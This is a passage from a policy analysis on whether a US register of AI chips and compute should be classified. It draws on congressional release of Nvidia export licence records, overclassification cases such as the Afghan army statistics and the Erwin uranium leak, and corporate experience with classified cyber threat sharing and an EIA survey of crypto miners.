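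Outsiders quickly used the records to trace a buyer's connections. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, compared the buyers with an investigation by the New York Times and the research firm Strider. It found that the customer for the 40,800 chips was a subsidiary of a company that the investigation had linked to relatives of the former head of Megaspeed. According to the committee, every application had listed the risk of diversion as "low". A family link does not prove a sale is improper, but an official who reads only the application form could easily miss it.

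Readers can also use the records to correct politicians' claims. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips had gone to such companies. But RedState pointed out that the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover. Tencent was already on the list, and its 150,000 chips were about 17% of the total. That is still a lot of chips, but the charge that Commerce ignored the Pentagon holds for little more than half of those that went to the four companies.

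The records showed approvals but not where any chips were. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. A compute record that included chip locations would be more useful than licensing data to both the committee and a spy, so members might be more reluctant to publish it.

A committee can also question the people involved. On 2 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) publicly described an interview in which Nvidia's chief lawyer answered questions about the company's contacts with the government over Megaspeed. The committee could hardly have published this account if the questions had drawn on classified records.

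### The 2025 law on yearly licensing reports

A committee's right to request information is useful only if the committee knows what to request. In December 2023 the Foreign Affairs Committee reported that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even those on the Entity List. Ronny Jackson, a Republican from Texas, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, then sponsored a bill to require automatic reports to Congress on export licence applications, according to WorldECR's *US law grants Congressional oversight of export licence applications* (2025). President Trump signed it on 19 August 2025.

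Congress's *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires Commerce to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a yearly report on export licence applications. For each application, the report must list the applicant, the goods, the end-user and its location, the estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also list the date, place and result of each check on how buyers use the goods. Individual entries are confidential, but the totals are not. Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardise an ongoing investigation. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the committees could already have requested all of this information.

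The law covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on one of two Commerce lists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. Being on the Pentagon's list does not count, so the report could leave out large AI chip sales to a company like Tencent. It could also leave out sales to Megaspeed, which is in Singapore, a country not under an arms embargo. To see those records, the committee would have to suspect something and then ask for them.

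Exporters worried that the reports would bring them trouble. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* that companies named in a report could face congressional inquiries and should consider whether a sale was worth the attention. He also expected BIS to take longer to review these applications. If a report leaked, a company could sue, but its reputation would already have suffered. The November release shows that the worry about publicity was reasonable, and that a committee can lawfully publish names without a leak.

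The first report was due by 19 August 2026. Neither the committees nor Commerce seems to have announced its delivery, and Mast's announcement in November did not mention it. Under the confidentiality clause, the public can't even tell whether BIS delivered the report on time, or at all.

### What classification would take away

Congress would still have a right to the data if the register were marked Secret, but that right would be harder to use. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their aides, who do most of the reading, do. A committee would have to keep the register in a secure room and discuss it in closed hearings. It could not easily ask a chip dealer or a rival company whether an entry looked odd.

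Members would also have to be careful about what they said. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later ruled that prosecutors could not question him about it. But members can still be punished by their own chamber, and the protection does not cover television interviews. Section 1761(h) does not mention classified information, so the executive would surely argue that a committee vote could not remove a Secret marking, and few members would want to test that argument.

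Auditors with clearances could still read the record. But BIS would normally review GAO's draft for secrets before publication, and might cut the finding that made BIS look worst. GAO also can't sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A chip register would not ordinarily count as either, though one that included tips from informants might come close.

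Courts already have only a small role in export control. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 statute from the general law that lets people challenge agencies in court, though it leaves FOIA in place. Classification would cause more trouble in criminal trials. To use the register against a smuggler, prosecutors might have to ask the judge to approve an unclassified summary of the entries. If the judge found that the summary was unfair to the defendant, prosecutors might drop the case.

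Classification would probably affect employees who see wrongdoing the most. Federal law protects an employee who tells a journalist about lawbreaking or gross mismanagement, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had revealed a plan to cut protection on flights, because only a regulation had barred him from telling the press. By the same logic, a CUI label alone would not remove an employee's protection. A BIS analyst could say publicly that her office had not opened its chip reports for six months, as long as she revealed nothing from the reports. If BIS had classified that fact along with the register, she would risk her job and possibly prosecution. She could still go to the inspector general, and usually to Congress.

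### Whether the intelligence committees could do the checking

Defenders of classification can reply that Congress routinely oversees secret programmes. The House and Senate intelligence committees have cleared staff, secure rooms and the power to demand documents. They could read descriptions of company defences that are too sensitive to publish, and compare the register with intelligence on smuggling. A few well-informed readers would probably judge some questions better than the public could, such as whether BIS follows up on missing chips.

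The intelligence committees have a way to make classified information public. If the House committee votes to release something and the President objects, the full House can decide. The committee began this process in 2018 with a memo on the surveillance of a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and Trump approved the release. The process would be much harder to use against a President who wanted to keep the record secret.

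The intelligence committees would not automatically oversee the register, however, because their job is to oversee intelligence activities and BIS regulates trade. A register at Commerce would stay with the Foreign Affairs and Banking committees even if BIS marked it Secret. Congress could give the intelligence committees a share of the work, but they would have to learn export licensing and find time for it while also overseeing the spy agencies.

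Cleared readers would also lack some of the knowledge they needed. Outsiders found much of what they did in November by matching buyers' names with company ownership and newspaper reports. A committee's staff could do the same, but they would have to spot each link themselves, since they could not show the names to the people most likely to recognise them. They could more easily judge whether BIS had followed its procedures than whether a particular buyer was a front or a competitor had received worse treatment.

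## How overclassification has hampered other kinds of oversight

Congress and auditors would lose less if officials classified only the parts of a compute record that would help a spy, such as descriptions of company defences. But US officials often classify more than necessary. Overclassification has kept taxpayers from learning how a war was going, led legislators to write a law around a secret, and reportedly shut medical experts out of meetings about an epidemic. It could affect a compute record too, though none of these cases is exactly like it.

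### How much the government overclassifies

In 1994 Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms and John Deutch, who had just stepped down as director of the Central Intelligence Agency, so it was not made up of campaigners for openness. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the Commission found that leaks had become "almost routine" and that neither the public nor officials trusted the classification system. It complained that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret".

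The Commission also concluded that the government would protect its secrets better if it had fewer of them. People who see a Secret marking on harmless documents every day are likely to take it less seriously on dangerous ones. If that is right, classifying too much of a compute record could weaken the protection of the parts that need it.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reached a similar view in 2004. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. The same year, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, suggested to a House subcommittee that about half of classified material was overclassified. Both figures are guesses by experienced readers, and Kean read most of his documents after the attacks, when some had probably become less sensitive.

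Inspections produce firmer numbers, but they don't measure how much is overclassified. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors from the office, which supervises classification, read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and a document's paperwork doesn't show whether its contents need to be secret.

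Counts of classified documents are also unreliable. One agency told the inspectors that it had created hundreds, but most turned out to be replies to emails or forwarded copies. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) reports that original classification decisions rose by 14% in the 2015 fiscal year while derivative ones, which carry over earlier markings, fell by 32%, so it is hard to say whether the government became more or less secretive that year.

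The 2024 inspections also found faults in agencies' classification guides, which matters more for a compute record. Employees use these guides to decide what kinds of information are secret and at what level. ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgement, and two did not give a level for each item. ISOO did not say which agencies' guides had which faults, so these may not be Commerce's. But BIS would need a guide for its register, and if that guide were vague about chip counts, an analyst would probably mark them Secret to be safe.

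### What successful appeals show

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) hears final appeals about secrecy. In the 2024 fiscal year it ruled on 33 documents that members of the public wanted released. It released 20 in full and six in part, or 79% in total, and kept seven entirely secret. *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an older count of 1,195 documents, of which the panel released 64% in full or in part.

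These rates don't show that the government overclassifies most documents, because requesters appeal only when they expect to win or badly want the document. A few historians file most of the appeals. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), an article in an online journal for legal researchers, reports that three people had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals then waiting. A single appeal can also dominate a year's result, as in 2024, when one about the 1991 Gulf War supplied 18 of the 33 documents.

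The documents are also old. The panel released papers from 1961 on US involvement in Laos. Officials may have been right to classify them at the time, and a reversal after sixty years shows only that they stayed secret too long. The panel also does not always favour release. In 2026 it upheld the classification of three documents in full and twice backed the CIA's refusal to say whether records existed, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

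The reversals are still some evidence of overclassification, because the panel's members come from the agencies that do most of the classifying and have good reason to respect each other's judgement. FAS points out that in several cases the panel overruled one of its own members.

A better test would have reviewers from another agency re-mark a random sample of last year's classified documents without seeing the original markings. It is reasonable to believe that overclassification is common, since people who ran the system say so, but without such a test nobody can say with confidence whether it affects a tenth of classified documents or most of them.

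### Why officials classify too much

The commission on the September 2001 attacks thought that incentives favored secrecy, because officials could lose their jobs or go to prison for sharing too much but faced no penalty for classifying too much. In principle, Executive Order 13526 lets agencies punish people who knowingly classify something that doesn't qualify. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, tried to get officials disciplined for classifying an email that he considered harmless and that prosecutors had used against an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA). ISOO concluded that the officials had not broken the rules.

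Overclassification spreads when people copy markings from one document to another. Suppose BIS makes the combined capacity of large US clusters Secret, and an analyst mentions that figure once in a memo about companies that file late. The memo as a whole becomes Secret. A colleague who quotes only the part about late filings should leave the quotation unmarked, but may copy the marking from the top of the page because that feels safer. The fact that companies file late would then be treated as secret too.

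Officials are supposed to prevent overclassification by marking each paragraph separately. The appeals panel decided only one internal challenge in the 2024 fiscal year, upholding the NSA's decision but telling the agency to mark the information in finer detail. Training should help too, though ISOO found that one agency's course on derivative classification left out some of the forbidden reasons for classifying, which include hiding mistakes. Across the government, 1,661 officials may classify new information, and ISOO thinks many of them do not need that power. Only three of them are at Commerce, so overclassification of a compute record would more likely come from copying existing classifications than from too many original decisions.

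Slow review leaves classification errors in place. The appeals panel decided 14 appeals in the 2024 fiscal year, closed 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones. With about 1,200 waiting, it would need some fifty years to clear the queue at that rate, so a classified list of chips would be obsolete long before the panel reached it. Agencies cause part of the delay. LLRX found that the panel was waiting for them to send the documents in 400 cases, 290 of them from before 2018. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) explains that the panel also attracts appeals because it often rules for requesters.

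Even a list of sites that nobody uses can stay secret for decades. In 1962, workers finished Project Greek Island, a bunker under a West Virginia hotel where Congress could shelter from nuclear war. The Washington Post revealed it in 1992. In March 2026, the panel released parts of a document about places the government had surveyed for the project, but kept the rest classified. There may be good reasons for that, though officials in 1962 probably didn't expect the document's secrecy to still be under debate in 2026.

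### Attempts at reform

The Moynihan Commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification, so that the rules would no longer depend on each President. *Moynihan commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, from the press freedom group RCFP, describes the time limits the commission wanted. Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified that it was still necessary, and after thirty unless the agency could demonstrate that release would do harm. A national centre would oversee declassification.

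Members of Congress from both parties who had served on the Commission introduced the Government Secrecy Act in both chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*. It never became law. Congress created an advisory board on declassification in 2000, and President Obama set up a national declassification centre by executive order in 2009. Tom Blanton, who directs a private archive of declassified documents, told Congress in 2016 that most of the Commission's proposals had never been carried out, according to Unredacted's *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*.

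Later efforts had similar results. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to check how well their agencies followed classification rules, but left the rules themselves to the President. In its report for the 2018 fiscal year, ISOO said that users of the classification system rightly considered it unsustainable. In June 2022 the White House began a review meant to overhaul the rules for classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), but the review had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. It may even have done some harm, because many agencies slowed their work on CUI while they waited for the new rules.

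The changes in 2026 are more modest. In August, ISOO issued new procedures that let the appeals panel settle many appeals with one ruling on a type of information and require ISOO to check that agencies put the panel's rulings into their classification guides. This check could matter a good deal, because LLRX had found that agencies largely ignored rulings once a case was over. In November, the Defense Department introduced a system to make its growing volume of classified material easier to manage, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). This would help people who use the material, but it does not by itself reduce the volume.

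Classification can keep overseers' own records from the public even when the overseers want them released. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that some of the 9/11 Commission's records were still classified against the commission's wishes. They included 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the President before the attacks. The appeals panel released some newly declassified records for the 25th anniversary in September 2026. A commission that investigated a failure in chip enforcement could face the same problem if it relied on a classified register.

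### The Afghan army's numbers

The closest parallel to a compute record is a set of statistics on the Afghan security forces, which the United States spent tens of billions of dollars to build. The statistics covered how many soldiers and police there were, how many left the forces, and how well equipped the forces were. John Sopko, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, published them every quarter so that Congress and taxpayers could see what the money was buying.

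In January 2015 the US military command in Kabul classified most of this information, much of which Sopko's office had been publishing for years. General John Campbell, the commander, argued that insurgents could use it to plan attacks. The classified material included information about literacy training for recruits. After critics objected, the command declassified most of the data within days but kept detailed assessments of the forces' abilities secret.

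The secrecy returned in October 2017, when the command restricted figures on casualties, troop numbers, departures and the condition of equipment. It said the Afghan government wanted the casualty figures kept secret. Sopko objected that the Afghans, the Taliban and the US military all knew what was going on, and that only the people paying for the war did not. Troop numbers became public again in spring 2018, and they had fallen by about a tenth in a year. The casualty figures stayed classified, but in January 2019 the Afghan president, Ashraf Ghani, said publicly that more than 45,000 members of the security forces had died since he took office in 2014.

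Congress could still read the restricted figures in a classified annex to Sopko's reports, so the secrecy mainly affected the public and outside analysts. The Afghan forces collapsed within weeks in August 2021. Sopko said afterwards that nearly all the information needed to judge whether they could fight had been kept from the public. Publishing it probably would not have saved the forces, since legislators had the annex and plenty of bad news was already public. But the secrecy made it easier for officials to keep claiming progress, because fewer people could contradict them with numbers.

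A compute record would likewise measure capacity, come largely from sources other than the US government, and help outsiders judge the officials in charge. An adversary might already know much of it. Like Ghani, a chip owner could lawfully announce a figure that a BIS analyst could not repeat from the register.

The military's caution is easier to defend than secrecy about compute records would be, because soldiers' lives could depend on the Afghan data. Sopko also had years of published figures, so people noticed when later ones were missing. If BIS classified a compute record from the start, nobody outside would know what was missing, and no inspector general has a duty to publish chip figures every quarter.

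Officials can also avoid embarrassing numbers by no longer collecting them. In 2018, the command in Kabul stopped counting how many districts the Afghan government controlled, as the results looked increasingly poor. It said the counts were of little use in making decisions. The record in the Chip Security Act would be optional, so Commerce could do the same without a secrecy order.

### A surveillance law written around a secret

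Secrecy can also make legislation worse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government order American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In 2022, the court that supervises this surveillance ruled that one company did not meet the law's definition of a provider. An appeals court agreed in 2023 and said that any change was up to Congress. The government blacked out the company's name and type of service in the published versions of both rulings.

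Congress wanted to close the gap without revealing what it was. In April 2024 it extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups warned that this could cover landlords and office cleaners. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the law was aimed at cloud-computing data centres. The government has not publicly confirmed this.

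Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accepted that the wording could be improved and promised to narrow it. The Justice Department promised to use the new definition only for the kind of company in the court case. Warner's committee later approved a narrower definition that relied on the secret rulings for its details, but the final bill in December 2024 did not include it. The public therefore had to rely on the department's promise and could not check whether officials kept it.

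The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose the classified part of a compute record showed that smugglers mainly used one type of leasing company. Congress might not be able to name that type in a law without revealing what BIS knew, so it might require every company that leases computers to get a licence. Honest companies would struggle to propose better wording because they wouldn't know what the problem was.

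Secrecy was easier to justify in the surveillance case, however. A foreign target who learned that officials could not collect data from a certain kind of company might start using one. Most of a compute record would not help anyone evade surveillance this way, although the entries on smuggling might. Congress could also write most rules about chips without using classified entries, because the speed and price of a chip are public.

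### The coronavirus meetings

Classification can exclude people whose help the government needs. In March 2020 Reuters reported that the White House had told the US health department to hold its main discussions of the new coronavirus in a secure room. Four unnamed officials said dozens of these meetings had taken place since mid-January. The topics included quarantines, travel restrictions and how far infections had spread. Some government experts could not attend because they had no security clearances.

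A White House spokesman responded that the administration had insisted on transparency from the start. Some of the material may have come from intelligence on China, which would explain holding some meetings in a secure room, but not necessarily all of them. The public does not know what the excluded experts would have said, so no one can link the secrecy to a particular bad decision. The account comes from anonymous sources, and of the four cases it provides the weakest evidence of actual damage.

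It does show how an agency can apply one level of secrecy to a whole subject because part of it is sensitive. BIS could make that mistake with the file it proposed in 2024, which would have combined descriptions of company defences with the results of safety tests on AI models. If tests suggested that a model could help someone make a pathogen, BIS would want to consult biologists quickly, many of whom would lack clearance. BIS would seldom need such urgent advice about a register that listed only chips. It could also keep a list of cleared specialists in advance, which is harder to do for an unexpected epidemic.

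### Whether avoiding classification avoids the harm

An accident in Tennessee shows that officials can hide a lot without classifying it. On 6 March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin run by Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company that makes fuel for the US Navy. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker.

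The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plant, did not tell the public about the accident for about 13 months. In 2004 it had agreed with the Energy Department's naval reactor office to mark papers about the plant "Official Use Only", a label below classification. Officials were worried about terrorists, and some of the papers described sensitive material. But the label covered the whole file, including the accident report and an order in early 2007 that changed the plant's licence. Residents had a legal right to ask for a hearing on that order, but they could not use it because they did not know the order existed.

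They found out in the spring of 2007, when the regulator described the spill in a yearly report to Congress. Members of a House committee objected that summer. The regulator then published the order again, gave residents another chance to ask for a hearing and put most of the withheld documents back in its public library.

Like the file in Erwin, a compute record would put a private company's dangerous details and ordinary facts under a single label, which is what caused the trouble there. Unlike the material that leaked in Erwin, a list of chips would pose little direct danger to neighbours. The strongest parallel is again with the wider 2024 file, which could contain both a report of a dangerous failure during a test and a description of the company's guards.

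"Official Use Only" was one of more than a hundred labels that agencies used for sensitive unclassified material. CUI was meant to replace them with one set of rules, but only half of the 82 agencies that ISOO tracked had finished their CUI policies by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Commerce had finished its policy, along with its physical and computer safeguards. ISOO's director told ClearanceJobs that CUI was ready for immediate improvement and argued for consistent markings.

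Some evidence suggests that officials overuse the label "controlled unclassified information" (CUI). The Pentagon's weapons-testing office publishes a yearly report on how well new weapons work. In early 2022 it moved some of its findings into a second version marked CUI, which went to Congress but not to the public. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained that version and published it. Earlier public reports had contained similar details, which weakens any argument that the military had to withhold the findings to keep enemies from studying its weapons' weaknesses.

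Nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are. A 2023 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff and contractors often left required CUI markings off documents, which is a different fault from overusing the label. Both faults can arise when people do not understand the rules and mark everything or nothing, depending on which seems less likely to get them into trouble.

A CUI marking is not in itself a ground for refusing a FOIA request, but that could soon change. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold CUI from the public. That power would belong to the Defense Secretary and would not directly cover a register at Commerce, whose entries the export statute already protects. But if other departments got the same power, BIS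 could use a CUI label to withhold papers about how it runs the register, which the confidentiality clause may not cover.

Avoiding classification therefore only partly protects the public. At first, residents of Erwin knew no more than they would have if the regulator had stamped the accident report Secret. But because the report was unclassified, the mistake of withholding it was easier to discover and correct. The regulator could describe the accident in an ordinary report to Congress and release most of the file a few months after legislators complained, without asking a classification authority to approve each page. Legislators could also discuss the accident openly with the people who lived near the plant.

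### What defenders of secrecy can reply

Defenders of classification can fairly object that these cases are a biased sample. People write about secrecy when it hides a failure, but they seldom hear about it when it keeps a list from a saboteur. If classifying a compute record prevented an attack on a large data centre, nobody would know which attack it had prevented. A fair comparison would also count the losses that secrecy prevented, but the government could not publish many of them even if it knew about them.

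They could add that general complaints about overclassification are weak evidence about one small register. The Deputy Under Secretary at BIS could decide item by item what to classify, give each decision an early end date and write a clear guide. That is a good answer for the first edition, but it is less convincing for the memos, briefings and emails that other officials would write from it over the following years, where the copying happens.

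The harms of secrecy can be as hard to see as its benefits. In August 2001 US agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had aroused suspicion at a flight school, but did not publicise it. According to the commission on the September 11 attacks, one of the plotters told interrogators that the organiser would have cancelled the attacks if he had known about the arrest. Statements made under interrogation can be false, but if this one is true, openness would have prevented the attacks and nobody would have known. Even the financial cost of secrecy is uncertain. Agencies told ISOO that they spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed or only how agencies accounted for it.

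Cases in which officials reversed their decisions partly test whether disclosure causes harm. The Afghan troop figures were public for years before 2015, and most became public again within days of being classified. The Tennessee papers went back into a public library. No one seems to have shown that either release led to an attack. This is weak evidence that the releases were harmless, because insurgents don't explain where they got their information. But the officials who had warned of harm were best placed to find it and had a strong reason to report it.

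## What secrecy does to company participation

A compute record can only be as good as the answers companies give. The United States can order companies to report, but a reluctant company can interpret a reporting threshold narrowly, answer late and briefly, or go to court. A willing company might mention a planned cluster before it has to, or point out that two filings count the same chips.

Classification could make companies more willing to participate by keeping their plans from rivals and the press. It could also make them less helpful, because they could not see, correct or use the records the government holds about them. The evidence for the second effect is better, though most of it comes from another field, the sharing of cyberattack warnings.

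### What classification could reassure companies about

Companies worry about disclosure. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector* describes a 2010 audit by GAO, Congress's auditor, in which federal agencies said that companies hesitated to share proprietary information because they feared it would become public and reduce their market share. Compute data are at least as sensitive. A rival that knew a company was about to double its cluster could try to outbid it for electricity.

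The confidentiality clause already protects companies well against journalists, so a Secret marking would mainly reassure companies that fear another release of licensing records like the one in November 2026. The trade bodies that commented on the BIS proposal did not ask for classification, but they wrote two years before that release and may have changed their minds.

Some companies are more worried about the government itself. Federal inspectors general review cyber threat sharing every two years. In the latest review, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), Justice Department officials said some companies expected that cooperating with law enforcement would bring them regulatory trouble. A Secret marking would not ease that worry, since the regulator could still read the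 file.

Classification might even make the worry worse. GAO's 2023 audit *Critical Infrastructure Protection* cites an earlier finding by inspectors general that companies held back information because they did not understand how agencies used and protected it. Under classification, BIS could promise Larkmoor that no journalist would see its filing, but might be unable to tell it which agencies had seen it.

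### What a company would have to do

A company that only files data would need no clearances, because its own figures would stay unclassified. Larkmoor would need them only if BIS wanted to tell it something classified, or if it wanted to see the register.

To keep classified material on its premises, Larkmoor would need a site clearance, and BIS or an already cleared company would have to sponsor it and explain why it needed access. Larkmoor would then have to declare its foreign ties, including any foreign holder of 5% or more of its shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and large revenues from abroad. Its chief executive and security managers would need clearances too. If a foreign owner could influence the company, Larkmoor would have to limit that influence. Under the strictest arrangements, cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares.

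Every employee who read the material would also need a clearance. In 2025 a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and a Secret clearance was faster but still took months. The government pays for the background investigations, so the main burdens on the company are security staff, secure space and the wait. A few Secret papers can go in an approved safe, but a computer that handles Secret data needs official approval and a controlled area around it. Foreign citizens cannot hold a clearance, although an agency can give a specialist with rare skills limited access to material up to Secret. This would be awkward for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers.

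Companies that only need to hear classified information can use a less demanding process. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can clear individual employees of companies that run vital infrastructure, and those employees then attend briefings in government rooms. According to the inspectors general, DHS authorised 256 clearances for its private-sector partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI can also grant short-term access after an abbreviated background check.

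| What the company does | Staff clearances | Cleared site | Limits on foreign staff and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files its own data | None | No | None |
| Answers an unclassified question about its filing | None | No | None |
| Attends a classified briefing in a government room | Only for those who attend | Usually not | Foreign staff normally cannot attend |
| Keeps classified parts of the register | For every reader, the chief executive and the security managers | Yes, with approved storage | Both apply |

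The number of clearances would be manageable for large domestic clusters. Suppose each of the 15 companies in BIS's highest estimate needed clearances for two people from each of the five kinds of team that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed. That would be 150 people, fewer than half as many as DHS cleared in 2024. But Commerce would have little experience to draw on. It authorised no clearances for sharing cyber threat information with companies in 2023 or 2024, and shared no such information with them.

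Classification is a much bigger obstacle for exported chips, because many of the companies that run them are foreign and could not normally get a US clearance. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could report its chips to a classified record but could not read the record.

Secrecy could also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose Larkmoor reports 120,000 chips, while its supplier reports selling it 150,000. If the register is confidential but not classified, BIS can ask the supplier for permission to show Larkmoor the sales list, and Larkmoor may spot that the list includes a cancelled order. If the comparison is classified, an official has to get approval before revealing it, and may instead just ask Larkmoor to check its figures. Larkmoor would recount its chips and confirm 120,000, and BIS would still not know why the numbers differ.

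### Classified warnings about cyberattacks

US agencies have tried for years to share secret information with companies that need it. They collect "indicators", technical clues such as an internet address that hackers use, and pass them on so that companies can block an attack. Some indicators come from intelligence and are classified.

In 2010, only 27% of the 56 industry representatives in GAO's survey said they were getting timely and useful threat information to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). Companies complained that they lacked clearances and a secure way to receive the data. Dark Reading reported that 16% said they had much access to classified or sensitive information.

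Thirteen years later, many of the same complaints remained. GAO spoke to 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, and 13 of the 21 called the limited sharing of classified or sensitive information a challenge. Transportation Department officials said that only companies with cleared staff could attend other agencies' classified briefings. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could read in classified reports that hackers had targeted transport companies, but the companies' names were hidden. The TSA found it difficult to get the names revealed, so it could not warn those companies.

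BIS could end up in the same position. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service was trying to recruit someone at Larkmoor, and put this in a classified annex to the register. Larkmoor would be best placed to act on the warning, but might have nobody allowed to receive it.

The clearest evidence about cost comes from CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS. It used classified indicators in two systems, one that protected federal agencies and one that companies could join. It shut both down in December 2023 and shared no classified indicators in 2024. CISA had cleared staff, a large budget and good reason to want the systems to work, but the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reports that the agency concluded using classified indicators had been "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted".

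The second system, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, had only about 15 participants in October 2022. The burden of secrecy may have kept companies away, but the system also had less to offer by then because CISA had stopped supplying new classified indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic. GAO does not separate the two explanations.

Agencies also struggled to move information out of classified systems. Commerce and Justice told the inspectors general that they had no workable way to transfer indicators from classified sources to the ordinary networks that needed protection. Treasury complained that the indicators it received from other agencies were typically classified, which made them much less useful, and that declassified ones often arrived without context. The previous review, covering 2021 and 2022, found similar problems. Treasury officials worried then that declassifying indicators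 could delay their use, according to Government Executive (2024).

None of this proves that classification was the main cause of late warnings. GAO describes one case in which the FBI told companies in March 2022 about attacks on election officials in October 2021, but GAO does not say that secrecy caused the five-month delay. The inspectors general concluded that agencies' sharing of indicators was generally timely and adequate in 2023 and 2024.

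Unclassified sharing has had its own failures. CISA runs a free system for exchanging unclassified indicators automatically. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record. The number of indicators fell by 93%. The DHS inspector general partly blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that one federal partner had stopped contributing. The volume later recovered, with DHS receiving about 1 million indicators in 2023 and 10 million in 2024. Removing secrecy evidently does not bring companies in if nobody recruits them or the data are poor.

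Companies seem to tolerate classification better when they already have clearances for other reasons. GAO reports that more than 1,000 companies share threat information through a Defense Department programme that works at both classified and unclassified levels. Many of them are defence contractors, whose contracts make a clearance worth having. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* warned that a similar classified network for other industries would require a massive expansion of access. AI companies with military contracts may find a classified compute record only a small extra burden, while a data-centre landlord would have to obtain clearances from scratch.

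Cyber threat sharing most resembles a compute record where companies receive information. A warning about an attack loses its value within days, and thousands of companies may need it. But a register of chips mostly collects information from companies, changes slowly, and can serve much of its purpose even if they never see it. Experience with cyber threat sharing is therefore a good reason to keep warnings and corrections unclassified where possible, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would file honestly.

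### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

A better test of willingness to file came in early 2024, when the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to survey cryptocurrency miners. Their sites, like AI data centres, are large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the survey, said the EIA wanted basic information on where the miners were and how much energy they used, to help prevent power cuts and price spikes in extreme weather.

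On 24 January, EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency approval of the survey instead of going through the usual process, which takes several months. The office agreed two days later. Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune that 82 companies were required to answer. On 22 February, the day before the deadline, an industry group called the Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. A federal judge in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days, and EIA reportedly agreed to set aside the answers it already had (TheEnergyMag's *Riot, TBC Seek Court Injunction on Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024)). The two sides settled on 1 March, and EIA withdrew the survey.

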